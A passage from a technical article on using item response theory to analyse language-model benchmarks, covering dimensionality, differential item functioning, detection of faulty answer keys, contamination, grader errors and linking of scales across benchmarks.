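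Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) contrasts this compensatory model with a noncompensatory one, which multiplies together the chances of success on each ability. The noncompensatory model seems more realistic for a question about the number of years between two obscure treaties. A language model with a 50% chance of recalling each date has about a 25% chance of recalling both, however good it is at subtraction.

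In an exploratory fit, every question can depend on every ability. The analyst can then rotate the axes without changing any predicted probability, so the data don't determine which direction is "ability 1". Names such as "truthfulness" are the analyst's interpretation of which questions go together. In a confirmatory fit, the analyst decides in advance which questions depend on which abilities.

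### Choosing the number of dimensions

Adding abilities to a model always improves its fit to the data used to fit it, so analysts need other criteria for choosing how many to include. In parallel analysis, they calculate how much variation each successive dimension accounts for and keep only the dimensions that account for more than they would in random data of the same size. They can also compare models using fit indices, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), or how well each model predicts answers left out of the fit.

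Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used the last method on HarmBench, where success means refusing a harmful request. They repeatedly hid a fifth of the responses from 81 language models on 398 items and predicted them. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when the predictions gave more probability to the actual outcomes.

| Fitted model | Abilities | Log-loss on hidden responses |
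|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, exploratory | 2 | 0.287 |
| 2PL, exploratory | 10 | 0.284 |
| 2PL, one ability per type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one ability per topic | 7 | 0.255 |

The one-dimensional 2PL is a poor baseline. It predicted much worse than the Rasch model, which is a special case of it, so it probably overfitted or the search failed. The 3PL is a fairer comparison. Going from the 3PL to the model with three assigned abilities raised the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 72% to 77%, a real but modest gain. The data reject a single ability, but they don't show how many there are, because going from two to ten exploratory abilities changed almost nothing.

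The three types were direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright ability correlated least with the others, at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the language model has memorised it, while the other items depend on its tendency to refuse.

### Truthfulness among eight safety benchmarks

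Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the ability of each of 134 language models on each of their eight safety benchmarks. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that explain the correlations between these abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

The criteria supported different numbers of factors. The comparative fit index, which should exceed 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. When the researchers fitted MIRT directly to the items, BIC was lowest with two abilities. The evidence for at least two abilities is therefore strong, but a third is less certain.

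Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness and refusal strictness correlated at only 0.01, so a model's position on one factor is almost no help in predicting its position on the other. This is a good reason not to average the two into one safety score.

It is much weaker evidence about factual reliability. The truthfulness factor is based on only two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, not rare facts, and Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests that a model should decline. The abilities on these two correlated at 0.52, and the factor is what they have in common. The near-zero correlation also doesn't hold for every pair of benchmarks, since TruthfulQA correlated at −0.56 with AHB, one of the refusal benchmarks. And because none of the eight benchmarks measures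 general capability, the analysis can't show whether truthfulness is separate from it.

### A strong general factor

Studies of capability benchmarks usually find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 language models. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category.

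Expert-level questions give a similar result. Sharma and colleagues found that subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components of responses to the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Their simulations showed that 29 language models were enough to detect clearly distinct subject abilities but not small differences between subjects. Model rankings also varied across subjects somewhat more than one factor would predict.

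How strong the general factor looks depends partly on which language models are sampled. Suppose that general ability has a standard deviation of 2 across a sample ranging from tiny models to the best available, and that knowledge of a particular field varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. General ability then accounts for 94% of the variance. Among the leading models alone, general ability might also have a standard deviation of 0.5, and it would then account for only 50%. People choosing between models usually compare similar ones, for which a second dimension matters more than these studies suggest.

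Whether benchmark scores appear to reflect one ability also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variance on five benchmarks across 19 models. But the correlation between scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult academic questions that wasn't among the five, was 0.04.

A single ability estimate can also hide a decline in truthfulness. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes Amber-6.7B, a language model whose TruthfulQA score fell during training. When the researchers estimated one ability from all their benchmarks, Amber's ability rose, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. Estimating a separate ability for each benchmark avoided this. Within single benchmarks, fits with two to five abilities were not consistently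 better than fits with one.

### Is factual knowledge a separate dimension?

Few of these studies include enough tests of pure recall to answer this question. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early factor analysis of 29 language models on HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks. The largest factor combined questions about facts with summarisation and logical deduction. It had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so factual knowledge and language comprehension may have been correlated simply because larger models were better at both.

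*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, fitted MIRT to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, without any information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Scores on MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.97 with the reasoning dimension. WMDP tests specialised knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm, and gives higher scores to models that know less. Its scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning and showed no significant correlation with safety. Models that did better on reasoning therefore tended to have more of this specialised knowledge.

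But ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety collection and the other six measured general reasoning, so safety and general reasoning were the two dimensions most likely to appear. Ai2 warns that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions. All the language models date from before April 2025.

Studies that measure knowledge separately from related skills find that they partly overlap. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) fitted one 2PL model to knowledge questions and another to reasoning questions. The two abilities were broadly correlated, but working out how to synthesise a molecule required much more reasoning than knowledge of the field would predict. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared how accurately 14 language models described things in Chinese with how well they located false passages in text. The correlation was 0.83, though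 with only 14 models the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The paper attributes the correlation to both tasks relying on the same memory of facts.

### Five skills on trivia questions

The most detailed picture for factual questions comes from CAIMIRA, a form of MIRT. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, applied it to quiz questions answered by 155 people and about 70 AI systems. Its formula is

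P(correct) = σ(Σ_k r_k(s_k − d_k))

where s_k is the respondent's skill in dimension k, d_k is the question's difficulty in that dimension, and r_k is the dimension's relevance to the question. The relevances add up to 1, so a chemistry question might put most of its weight on scientific knowledge. CAIMIRA calculates difficulty and relevance from the question's text.

Gor and colleagues chose five dimensions because adding more barely improved predictions. They interpreted these as:

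- abductive recall, or identifying something from indirect clues;
- history and events;
- scientific facts;
- cultural records, such as who wrote or composed a well-known work;
- complex semantics, where the wording is intricate but closely matches a reference text.

Measuring factual reliability as a single ability would hide differences between people and AI systems. People did better than the AI systems on abductive recall, while large language models often did better on history and events. Both groups did well on scientific facts.

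The five dimensions separate people, search programs and language models, and may be much less useful for comparing language models with one another. The search programs scored a point if the answer appeared anywhere in the documents they retrieved. The data also violate local independence, because Gor and colleagues made several items from each question by adding one clue at a time. They counted a person who answered one version correctly as correct on all later versions. The questions had been public since 2011, so some systems may have seen the answers in training. The language models are also now old.

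### Models of particular strengths and weaknesses

Instead of looking for a few named abilities, analysts can place language models and questions in a shared space. The latent space item response model (LSIRM) starts from the Rasch model and subtracts the distance between the language model's position z and the question's position w:

log-odds of success = θ − b − ‖z − w‖

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* applied a latent space item response model (LSIRM) to 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Two models with 70 billion parameters differed by only seven correct answers overall, but one was better at judging the order of adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

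Some reversals came from a preference for certain answer letters rather than from skill. Two versions of a Mistral model differed by 17 correct answers on the whole benchmark, but on one multiple-choice task the first version was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the second was about 35 points better when it was C. Such preferences can produce a dimension that looks like knowledge. Short-answer questions without options avoid this problem.

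*JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) represents each question and each language model as a vector. The direction of a question's vector depends on the question's content, and its length is the question's difficulty. A model's ability on a question is the component of the model's vector in the question's direction, and the log-odds of a correct answer are this ability minus the difficulty. Because ability depends on the question's direction, one model can be better at medicine and another at arithmetic.

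Yao and colleagues argue that 112 language models have no universal order, since stronger models often missed questions that weaker ones answered correctly. But the Rasch model also predicts such misses, because it gives the stronger model only a better chance on each question. They also found that many questions had negative discriminations in a 2PL fit. That would contradict a single ordering if the estimates were reliable, but the fit seems to have been poor, since it predicted near-unanimous results for 42.5% of the questions when only 2.7% had them. JE-IRT predicted individual answers better than five simpler methods, but none of these was a one-dimensional item response model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra dimensions contributed.

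### Testing for differential item functioning

A question that depends on a second ability will show differential item functioning (DIF) between groups of language models that differ in that ability. To detect DIF, a tester has to match the groups on the ability being measured, but the estimates of that ability come from questions that may themselves show DIF.

The usual solution is to use anchor items, which are questions the tester assumes to be equally difficult for both groups. The tester estimates all the difficulties separately in each group, then shifts one scale until the anchors agree on average. If the anchors come out 0.8 units harder in the second group and another question comes out 2.0 units harder, that question has a DIF of 1.2 units. If a model in the first group has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, an equally able model in the second group has a 23% chance. If the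 anchors have DIF in one direction, the DIF estimates for all the other questions will be wrong by the same amount.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used this method on translated benchmarks. The groups were the language versions of each test, and the respondents were just over 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers first checked whether questions kept their order of difficulty across languages, using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. On MGSM, which has 11 languages, W was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Unrelated rankings in 11 languages would give a W of about 0.09, so the agreement on discrimination was only slightly better than chance. Within a language, two halves of the model sample gave similar question parameters, so imprecise estimates are a less likely explanation for the low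 agreement.

The test for differential item functioning (DIF) used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors and compared each language with English. On average, 48% of the tested MGSM questions and 32% of the MMLU questions showed significant DIF. The average shift was 1.14 units on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. In Swahili, 69% of the MMLU questions showed DIF.

The exact percentages depend on the anchors and on standard errors calculated as if related models were independent, but the shifts are too large to come from sampling error alone. A difficulty estimated in English is therefore unreliable for the same question in another language, especially a distant one. Mathematical and factual content in science subjects seemed to translate better. The average W for difficulty in MMLU was 0.65 for science and medicine and 0.56 for the other subjects.

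### Developers and model families

Stewart and colleagues tested whether HarmBench items worked differently for 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They used the Mantel–Haenszel method, which sorts models into bands of similar ability, compares the groups' success rates on an item within each band, and combines the results. When they matched models on a single ability, 13 of the 398 items showed differential item functioning (DIF). When they matched models separately on the three types of request, only one item did.

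We would expect this drop if the developers' models differed in the balance of their abilities. Stewart and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove this, because the separate ability estimates could have absorbed real differences between the developers. The test was also weak, since each of the three bands would have only about seven OpenAI models and four Anthropic models if the sample were spread evenly.

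*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) used far more data, with 1,823 to 5,000 language models on each of five benchmarks. Zheng and Yang compared the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, adjusting for ability, then kept the half of the questions with the least DIF and ranked the models again. To avoid circular results, they chose the questions using models from one set of uploaders and ranked models from another.

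Overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. Among pairs within one percentage point of each other, however, 31–47% swapped on four of the benchmarks. This was 17 to 29 points more than with random selections of the same number of questions of similar difficulty and subject. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, these close pairs swapped no more often than with random selections. No family gained on every benchmark, so the results don't show a general bias towards any family.

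Before measuring DIF, Zheng and Yang chose the number of abilities that best predicted held-out answers. It was between 8 and 128, depending on the benchmark. An analysis of thousands of models can detect patterns far too small to find with 29 or 81, so the number of dimensions found depends partly on the amount of data. Some of these dimensions may reflect shared ancestry or answer format.

### Training cut-off dates

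For factual questions, a model's training cut-off (the date after which its training data contain little or nothing) is an obvious source of differential item functioning (DIF). Zheng and Yang grouped models by family and Stewart and colleagues by developer, but neither study grouped them by cut-off.

Suppose that a question is about an event from the spring of 2026, and that 5% of models with earlier cut-offs and 60% of those with later ones answer it correctly. The share of correct answers is 32.5% if half of the sampled models have later cut-offs and 54.5% if nine-tenths do. The question seems to become easier as testers add newer models, although no individual model has changed. Newer models also tend to be more able, so the question will probably appear to have high discrimination, and the 2PL will then give it extra weight. An older model that answers questions about earlier facts very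 well would get too low an ability estimate.

A tester could check for this by grouping models by training cut-off and using questions about facts settled long before the earliest cut-off as anchors. Questions whose answers change, such as who holds an office, need a date. Otherwise an older model may lose marks for an answer that was correct when its training ended. Differences in training data could produce similar effects between model families. For example, if one developer trained on a large news archive, its models might correctly answer questions that equally able models from other developers get wrong.

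DIF can reflect a real weakness in a model rather than a fault in the question. Lacking information about recent events is such a weakness if users will ask about them without giving the model a search tool. The tester should then report questions about recent facts as a separate category instead of deleting them. Zheng and Yang also don't treat their low-DIF questions as a better benchmark.

### When one number is enough

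An average error rate doesn't require factual reliability to be one ability if the test has the same mix of questions as the intended use. Model A's error rate of 10.5% is correct for a workload with 90% easy questions, however many abilities those questions test. Ai2 found a similar advantage for averages when ranking models on randomly chosen unseen questions, where the plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT. But BenchMIRT was better at predicting whether a model would answer a particular unseen question correctly. It was right 79% of the time, against 70% for a method that used only the model's average on the benchmark.

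A single score is also enough to roughly rank models whose scores are far apart, since few such pairs swap order when the questions change. It is a poor basis for choosing between two models whose scores differ by less than a point.

The assumption of a single ability matters most when someone uses results on one mix of questions to predict errors on another. A buyer who tested models A and B on mostly easy questions would choose A, but would get more errors than with B if the real workload was mostly hard. To check for this, a tester can split the questions into easy and hard halves, using difficulty estimates from other models, and rank the tested models on each half. The tester should rank them by correct answers and again by wrong answers, because a difference in how often the models abstain can reverse the second ranking while leaving the first unchanged.

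## Finding wrong answer keys and other faulty items

Some questions that nearly every model gets wrong have a wrong reference answer, or key. The grader then marks correct answers as errors. Suppose that a model's true error rate is 1% and that 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. Its measured error rate is about

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%

which is three times the true rate. For a model with a true error rate of 40%, the same keys raise the measured rate only to 41.2%, so wrong keys matter most for accurate models. They also hide differences between such models. A model with a true error rate of 2% would measure 3.96%, so it would seem to make only a third more errors than the first model when it really makes twice as many.

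Wrong keys are especially common among the questions that look hardest, because even strong models are marked wrong on them and an IRT fit therefore rates them as very difficult. If a 1,000-question benchmark has 20 wrong keys, and the best models fail those questions and only 30 others, 40% of the questions they fail are faulty. A tester who used the most difficult items to study errors on rare facts would partly be studying errors in the answer key.

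*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports a small audit of TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, that fits this pattern. In a sample of 25 questions marked correct and 25 marked incorrect, three answer keys were wrong, all for questions marked incorrect.

The share of faulty items can be far larger on hard tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 152 questions from three benchmarks on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. They blamed the model for only four of the failures and attributed the rest to faulty questions, keys or grading. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, removing questions raised the model's score from 47.3% (about 96 of 202) to 78.7% (about 91 of 116). The corrected score is probably somewhat too high, because the physicists checked only questions the model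 had failed and so left in any faulty ones it had passed.

### The forced-asymptote method

A wrong key can leave a recognisable pattern in the response matrix, because stronger models match it less often than weaker ones do. Land and Bikel search for this pattern with the 4PL, the IRT model that includes an upper asymptote d. They used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some items were multiple-choice questions, but most asked which of several responses to a prompt was best. The method has four steps:

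1. Remove items on which all generative models gave the same answer, and 137 more whose most common answer was tied or invalid. This left 19,164 items.
2. Estimate the models' abilities from the 16,300 items on which success correlated at more than 0.2 with accuracy on similar items. This keeps most of the suspicious items from distorting the abilities.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and fit each of the 19,164 items twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. The curve rises with ability in the first fit and falls towards zero in the second.
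4. Calculate Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1), where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, and rank the items by it. A positive value means that the falling curve fits better.

The four models from earlier have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If only the two weaker ones match the key, a rising curve can fit this pattern no better than a flat line at 50%, which gives it a probability of 6%. A steep falling curve gives it a probability of nearly 100%, so Δℓ is about 0.69. If only the two stronger models match the key, Δℓ is about −0.69.

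Estimating d freely and looking for low values works less well. In Land and Bikel's data, 12,357 estimates were above 0.999 and 151 were below 0.001, which leaves little to rank the items by. The fitting procedure can also settle on the wrong curve, as it did for one mislabelled item that got a d of 0.73 although a falling curve fitted it better.

### How well the method works

The table shows the share of the highest-ranked items that had wrong answer keys. It excludes items that Land and Bikel's labelling procedure classed as subjective, meaning that more than one answer was acceptable.

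| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced asymptote (Δℓ) | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten best models | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Supervised classifier using the four 4PL parameters | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Low correlation with accuracy on similar items | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Low d in an ordinary 4PL fit | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% |
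| Low discrimination in a 2PL fit | 95.0% | 72.5% |

Counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key works almost as well as the forced-asymptote method. Its precision in the top 200 items is 3.5 percentage points lower, a difference of seven items. With only 29 models, precision in the top 100 was 86% for the count and 90% for the forced-asymptote method, and with seven models simple disagreement did better. A tester with a small response matrix can reasonably start with the simple count.

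The labels behind these percentages came from GPT-5.4, which judged whether each key was right after reading other models' arguments for and against it. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it from the fit hardly changed the ranking. The more serious problem is that strong models may share a mistake. The ranking would then flag a correct key, and GPT-5.4 might also label it wrong. Land and Bikel read the top-ranked items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 detected many failures, though it sometimes judged a key correct when the item was subjective.

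Precision may also be lower on short factual questions. Many of the flagged items had errors that came from the rules used to build preference benchmarks, such as a one-sentence summary marked as better than a full recipe. Other errors were copied from older benchmarks. When one physics problem became a ten-option question in MMLU-Pro, the answer key changed from the correct 209.1 metres to 198.7 metres, and a later benchmark copied the mistake.

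The first step also discards some of the most suspicious items before the fit, namely the 27 on which all the generative models disagreed with the key. Land and Bikel judged 22 of them mislabelled and the other five subjective. On expert-level questions, though, some of the items that every model misses are surely just hard.

Under the Rasch model, success on any two questions should never correlate negatively across language models. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) therefore flagged the 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks that correlated least with the rest. Human reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 on the benchmark where this worked best. Precision improved with more models and more developers, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They acknowledge that valid questions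 can also correlate negatively if they test different abilities, so a sound question on a specialised subject could be flagged.

### Models with unusual response patterns

Person-fit statistics look for unusual rows in the response matrix instead of unusual columns. A common one, l_z, starts with the log-likelihood of a model's answers at its estimated ability:

l = Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

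l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

Suppose a model with an ability of 0 takes two easy questions (b = −2) and two hard ones (b = 2). If it gets only the easy ones right, l_z is 0.7. If it gets only the hard ones right, l_z is −5.4. The Rasch ability estimate is the same in both cases.

Schools use such statistics to look for fraud. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that l_z does not follow a standard normal distribution when ability is estimated, so the usual cutoffs can be wrong. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem by flagging any run with an l_z below the 10th percentile of 171 ordinary models. They then told models to be extra cautious on only some of a safety benchmark's items, and the test caught at least 80% of these runs.

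The person-fit test also flags 10% of ordinary models by design. If one model in 100 were manipulated, only about one in 13 flagged models would be a manipulated one. The test also misses a model that changes its behaviour equally on all items, because the change looks like a difference in ability. On a factual benchmark, a poor fit could mean that the model had memorised some hard questions, that it had unusual training data, or that the grader rejected the format of its answers to easy questions.

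### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions and answers were in a model's training data. If this is true of only one model, that model's ability estimate is too high. For example, a model that would otherwise get half of a set of equally difficult questions right scores 55% if it has memorised a random tenth of the answers, and its estimated ability rises by 0.2 units. If every model has memorised the same questions, those questions look too easy, but the ranking of the models may hardly change.

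*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 47% of its TruthfulQA sample online. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on questions found online and 75% on the rest. But accuracy was higher on the questions found online in only four of the 12 benchmarks. Removing those questions left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. A question found online wasn't necessarily in the training data, and questions that circulate as study aids may be easier.

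Another test for memorisation is whether a model can work out a hidden question from its answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, found that the strongest of 14 models could do this for about a quarter of the medical questions tested. The models were still accurate on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation probably explains little of their scores.

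Wrong keys can help detect contamination, because knowledge of the subject would not lead a model to match them. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a type of model that scores other models' responses, matched 78% of the keys flagged as wrong on preference benchmarks, while similar models matched 38%. The first model's training data may have included the labels, or its training may have taught it the rules that produced them. On a factual benchmark, a model could also repeat a wrong date because its training data included the same erroneous web page that the key's writer used.

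### Errors by the automatic grader

A grader can reject a correct answer even when the answer key is right. If it rejects a random 2% of correct answers, a model with a true error rate of 1% will have a measured error rate of 2.98%. Random rejections lower the upper asymptote. But if the grader tends to reject long answers or unfamiliar number formats, the ability estimates for models that write this way will be too low, and the response matrix can't show whether the cause is style or lack of knowledge.

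Rigid scoring rules cause some of the largest errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that repairing the scorer of a legal benchmark raised the number of accepted answers for each of three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. After a further correction, the model that had led by one answer came last. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) found that, on a benchmark of short questions about images, a language-model judge accepted 47.7% of one model's answers that the official scorer had marked wrong.

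These mistakes also distort measures of confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a confident correct answer marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence. Correcting such cases and a wrong answer key raised two models' measured accuracy by three and four points.

### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA is a widely used OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, kept a question only if two people had independently reached the same answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues attributed 15 of the 56 to grader errors, 13 to mistakes by the third person, and 28 to problems with the question or key. They therefore estimate that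 about 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

That estimate could miss errors in the sources. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so all three people may have copied the same mistake. The selection rule also favoured questions with wrong keys. A question qualified only if at least one of four model responses was marked wrong, which nearly always happens when the key is wrong.

Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later produced *SimpleQA Verified*, a repaired version with 1,000 questions. They removed most of the original questions for reasons unrelated to errors, such as near-duplication and uneven coverage of topics. The later steps show how the repairs affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted.

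| Stage | Questions left | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| After removing duplicates and balancing topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After resolving conflicting sources, non-numerical answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After resolving conflicting sources, numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After adding acceptable ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After removing easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

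Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the 1,218 questions (12%) because of ambiguous answers or conflicting sources. This is four times the share of questions originally estimated to be faulty. They used broader criteria. Their earlier steps had also favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which probably raised the share of faulty ones.

Changing how numbers were graded had almost as large an effect as removing the faulty non-numerical questions. The old grader had rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues allowed a margin of about 1% on 84 answers and about 5% on 12. Together, the repairs raised the score by 4.4 points, but removing 73 easy questions then lowered it by 2.8, so the final score is close to the original.

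Other models' scores changed by between −4.4 and +2.9 points. Only the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell significantly. GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model were among the three models used to select hard questions, which may partly explain these falls. Models with search tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, which suggests that its answer keys agree with what is on the web.

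### Why people need to check flagged items

When strong models get a fact wrong for the same reason, the item shows the same pattern as one with a wrong key. Six of the 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, had a positive Δℓ. Land and Bikel assumed that the keys were right because two independent experts had answered each question correctly. On these six items, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option.

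Common misconceptions and errors repeated across the web could have the same effect on factual questions. If a tester automatically deleted every flagged item, the strongest models would look more reliable than they are. So someone has to check each flagged key against a good source, preferably not the one used to write it.

Language models can shorten the search for faulty items. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), four models flagged suspicious items in fact-checking benchmarks, and five of the paper's authors then checked them by hand. They corrected wrong labels and moved ambiguous items to a separate dataset. Separating the two makes sense because an item can return to the benchmark once its key is corrected, while an ambiguous question has to be rewritten or dropped.

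Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged items, including ones that models got right. In Land and Bikel's data, GPT-5.4 labelled 81% of the 874 items flagged by a positive Δℓ as wrong or subjective, or about 710 items. It labelled only 3% of the unflagged items this way, but there were more than 18,000 of them, so that 3% comes to roughly 550 items.

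## Comparing models across different benchmarks

Correcting a benchmark's answer keys makes its scores more accurate but doesn't make them comparable with scores from another benchmark. To compare a model that took only SimpleQA Verified with one that took only AA-Omniscience, a tester has to put both models on the same ability scale, a step called linking.

Ability estimates from IRT models fitted separately to different benchmarks can't be compared directly, because each fit usually sets zero at the average ability of its own sample. Suppose 50 leading commercial models are tested on benchmark X and 50 small open ones on benchmark Y. A small model with an ability of 0.8 on Y's scale would seem to beat an average commercial model, which has an ability of 0 on X's.

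If the two response matrices have no models and no questions in common, the data can't correct this. The zero of Y's scale is arbitrary, so the answers fit equally well whether the small models are far worse or far better than the commercial ones. The tester needs either questions that appear in both tests or models that took both.

### Linking through shared questions

Questions that appear in both tests can serve as anchors, as in the tests for differential item functioning. Under the Rasch model, the gap between a question's difficulty on X's scale and its difficulty on Y's should be the same for every anchor, apart from estimation error. Here are three examples:

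| Shared question | Difficulty on X | Difficulty on Y | Y minus X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Average | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The same questions are 1.2 units harder on Y's scale because Y's models are weaker on average. The tester therefore subtracts 1.2 from every ability and difficulty on Y's scale to convert them to X's. The small model's ability of 0.8 on Y's scale becomes −0.4 on X's, which is below that of the average commercial model.

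In the 2PL, the scales can also differ in their unit, so the tester needs a multiplier A as well as a shift B:

θ_X = A·θ_Y + B, b_X = A·b_Y + B, a_X = a_Y / A

The mean-sigma method calculates A and B from the means and standard deviations of the anchors' difficulties:

A = SD(b_X) / SD(b_Y), B = mean(b_X) − A·mean(b_Y)

In the table, the two standard deviations are equal, so A is 1 and B is −1.2, as before. If the standard deviation of the difficulties were 1.25 times as large on Y as on X, and the averages stayed the same, A would be 0.8 and B would be −0.96. The small model would then be at −0.32.

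The mean-sigma method weights every anchor's difficulty equally, even though the difficulty of a question with a nearly flat curve is very uncertain. Characteristic-curve methods choose A and B so that the anchors' whole curves from the two fits match as closely as possible. A poor difficulty estimate then matters less, as long as the curve is roughly right over the range of the models' abilities.

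A third option is to combine both response matrices into one table, leave the missing cells empty, and fit a single IRT model to the observed answers. This needs no separate transformation because each anchor has only one difficulty, but separate fits make it easier to see when an anchor behaves differently in the two samples.

### How a bad anchor moves every model

Suppose the answer to question 3 leaked into the training data of Y's models, so its difficulty on Y is 0.7 instead of 2.2. The anchors now average 0.7 on Y, so the tester subtracts 0.7 instead of 1.2, which places every model in Y's sample 0.5 units too high on X's scale. The small model moves from −0.4 to 0.1 and overtakes the average commercial model. On a question that the small model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the linked scale would predict 62%.

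The mean-sigma method would do much worse with these anchors. The leak also shrinks the spread of the difficulties on Y, so A rises from 1 to about 2.4. A model at 3.0 on Y would get an ability of 5.5 on X's scale instead of 1.8.

Neither error changes the order of the models within Y's sample, so checking that ranking won't reveal either one. But the differences between the two difficulties would be 1.3, 1.0 and −0.2, and the tester could see that the third anchor doesn't fit. Dropping that anchor gives a shift of 1.15, close to the correct value. If the answers to all three questions had leaked to the same extent, the differences would still be similar and the tester would have no warning. With 30 anchors, one leak of this size would move the scale by only 0.05 units.

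Ordinary estimation error also shifts all the models' scores together. With 30 models in each sample, the difficulty of an average question has a standard error of about 0.40, so the difference between two separate estimates has a standard error of 0.57. Averaging over three anchors reduces this to 0.33, and over 50 to 0.08. Adding thousands of questions that appear in only one of the tests would hardly help.

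Artificial Analysis could use anchors to compare the two versions of AA-Omniscience, because some of the original questions remain in version 1.1. The questions it repaired wouldn't work as anchors, since a new wording or answer key can change a question's difficulty.

### Linking through shared models

A tester can also align the two scales using models that took both tests. Each of these models has an ability estimate on both scales, and the tester shifts one scale until the two sets of estimates have the same average.

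Putting questions from different benchmarks on one scale is much easier with language models than with people, who can rarely answer every question in a large collection. Li and colleagues divided their benchmarks into parts and calibrated each part separately, but they could still put all the questions on one scale because every model had answered every question. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes how to extend a scale when a model is too strong or too weak for the existing questions. A program writes new questions near that model's level, and a fixed panel of reference models answers them so that the tester can place them on the old scale.

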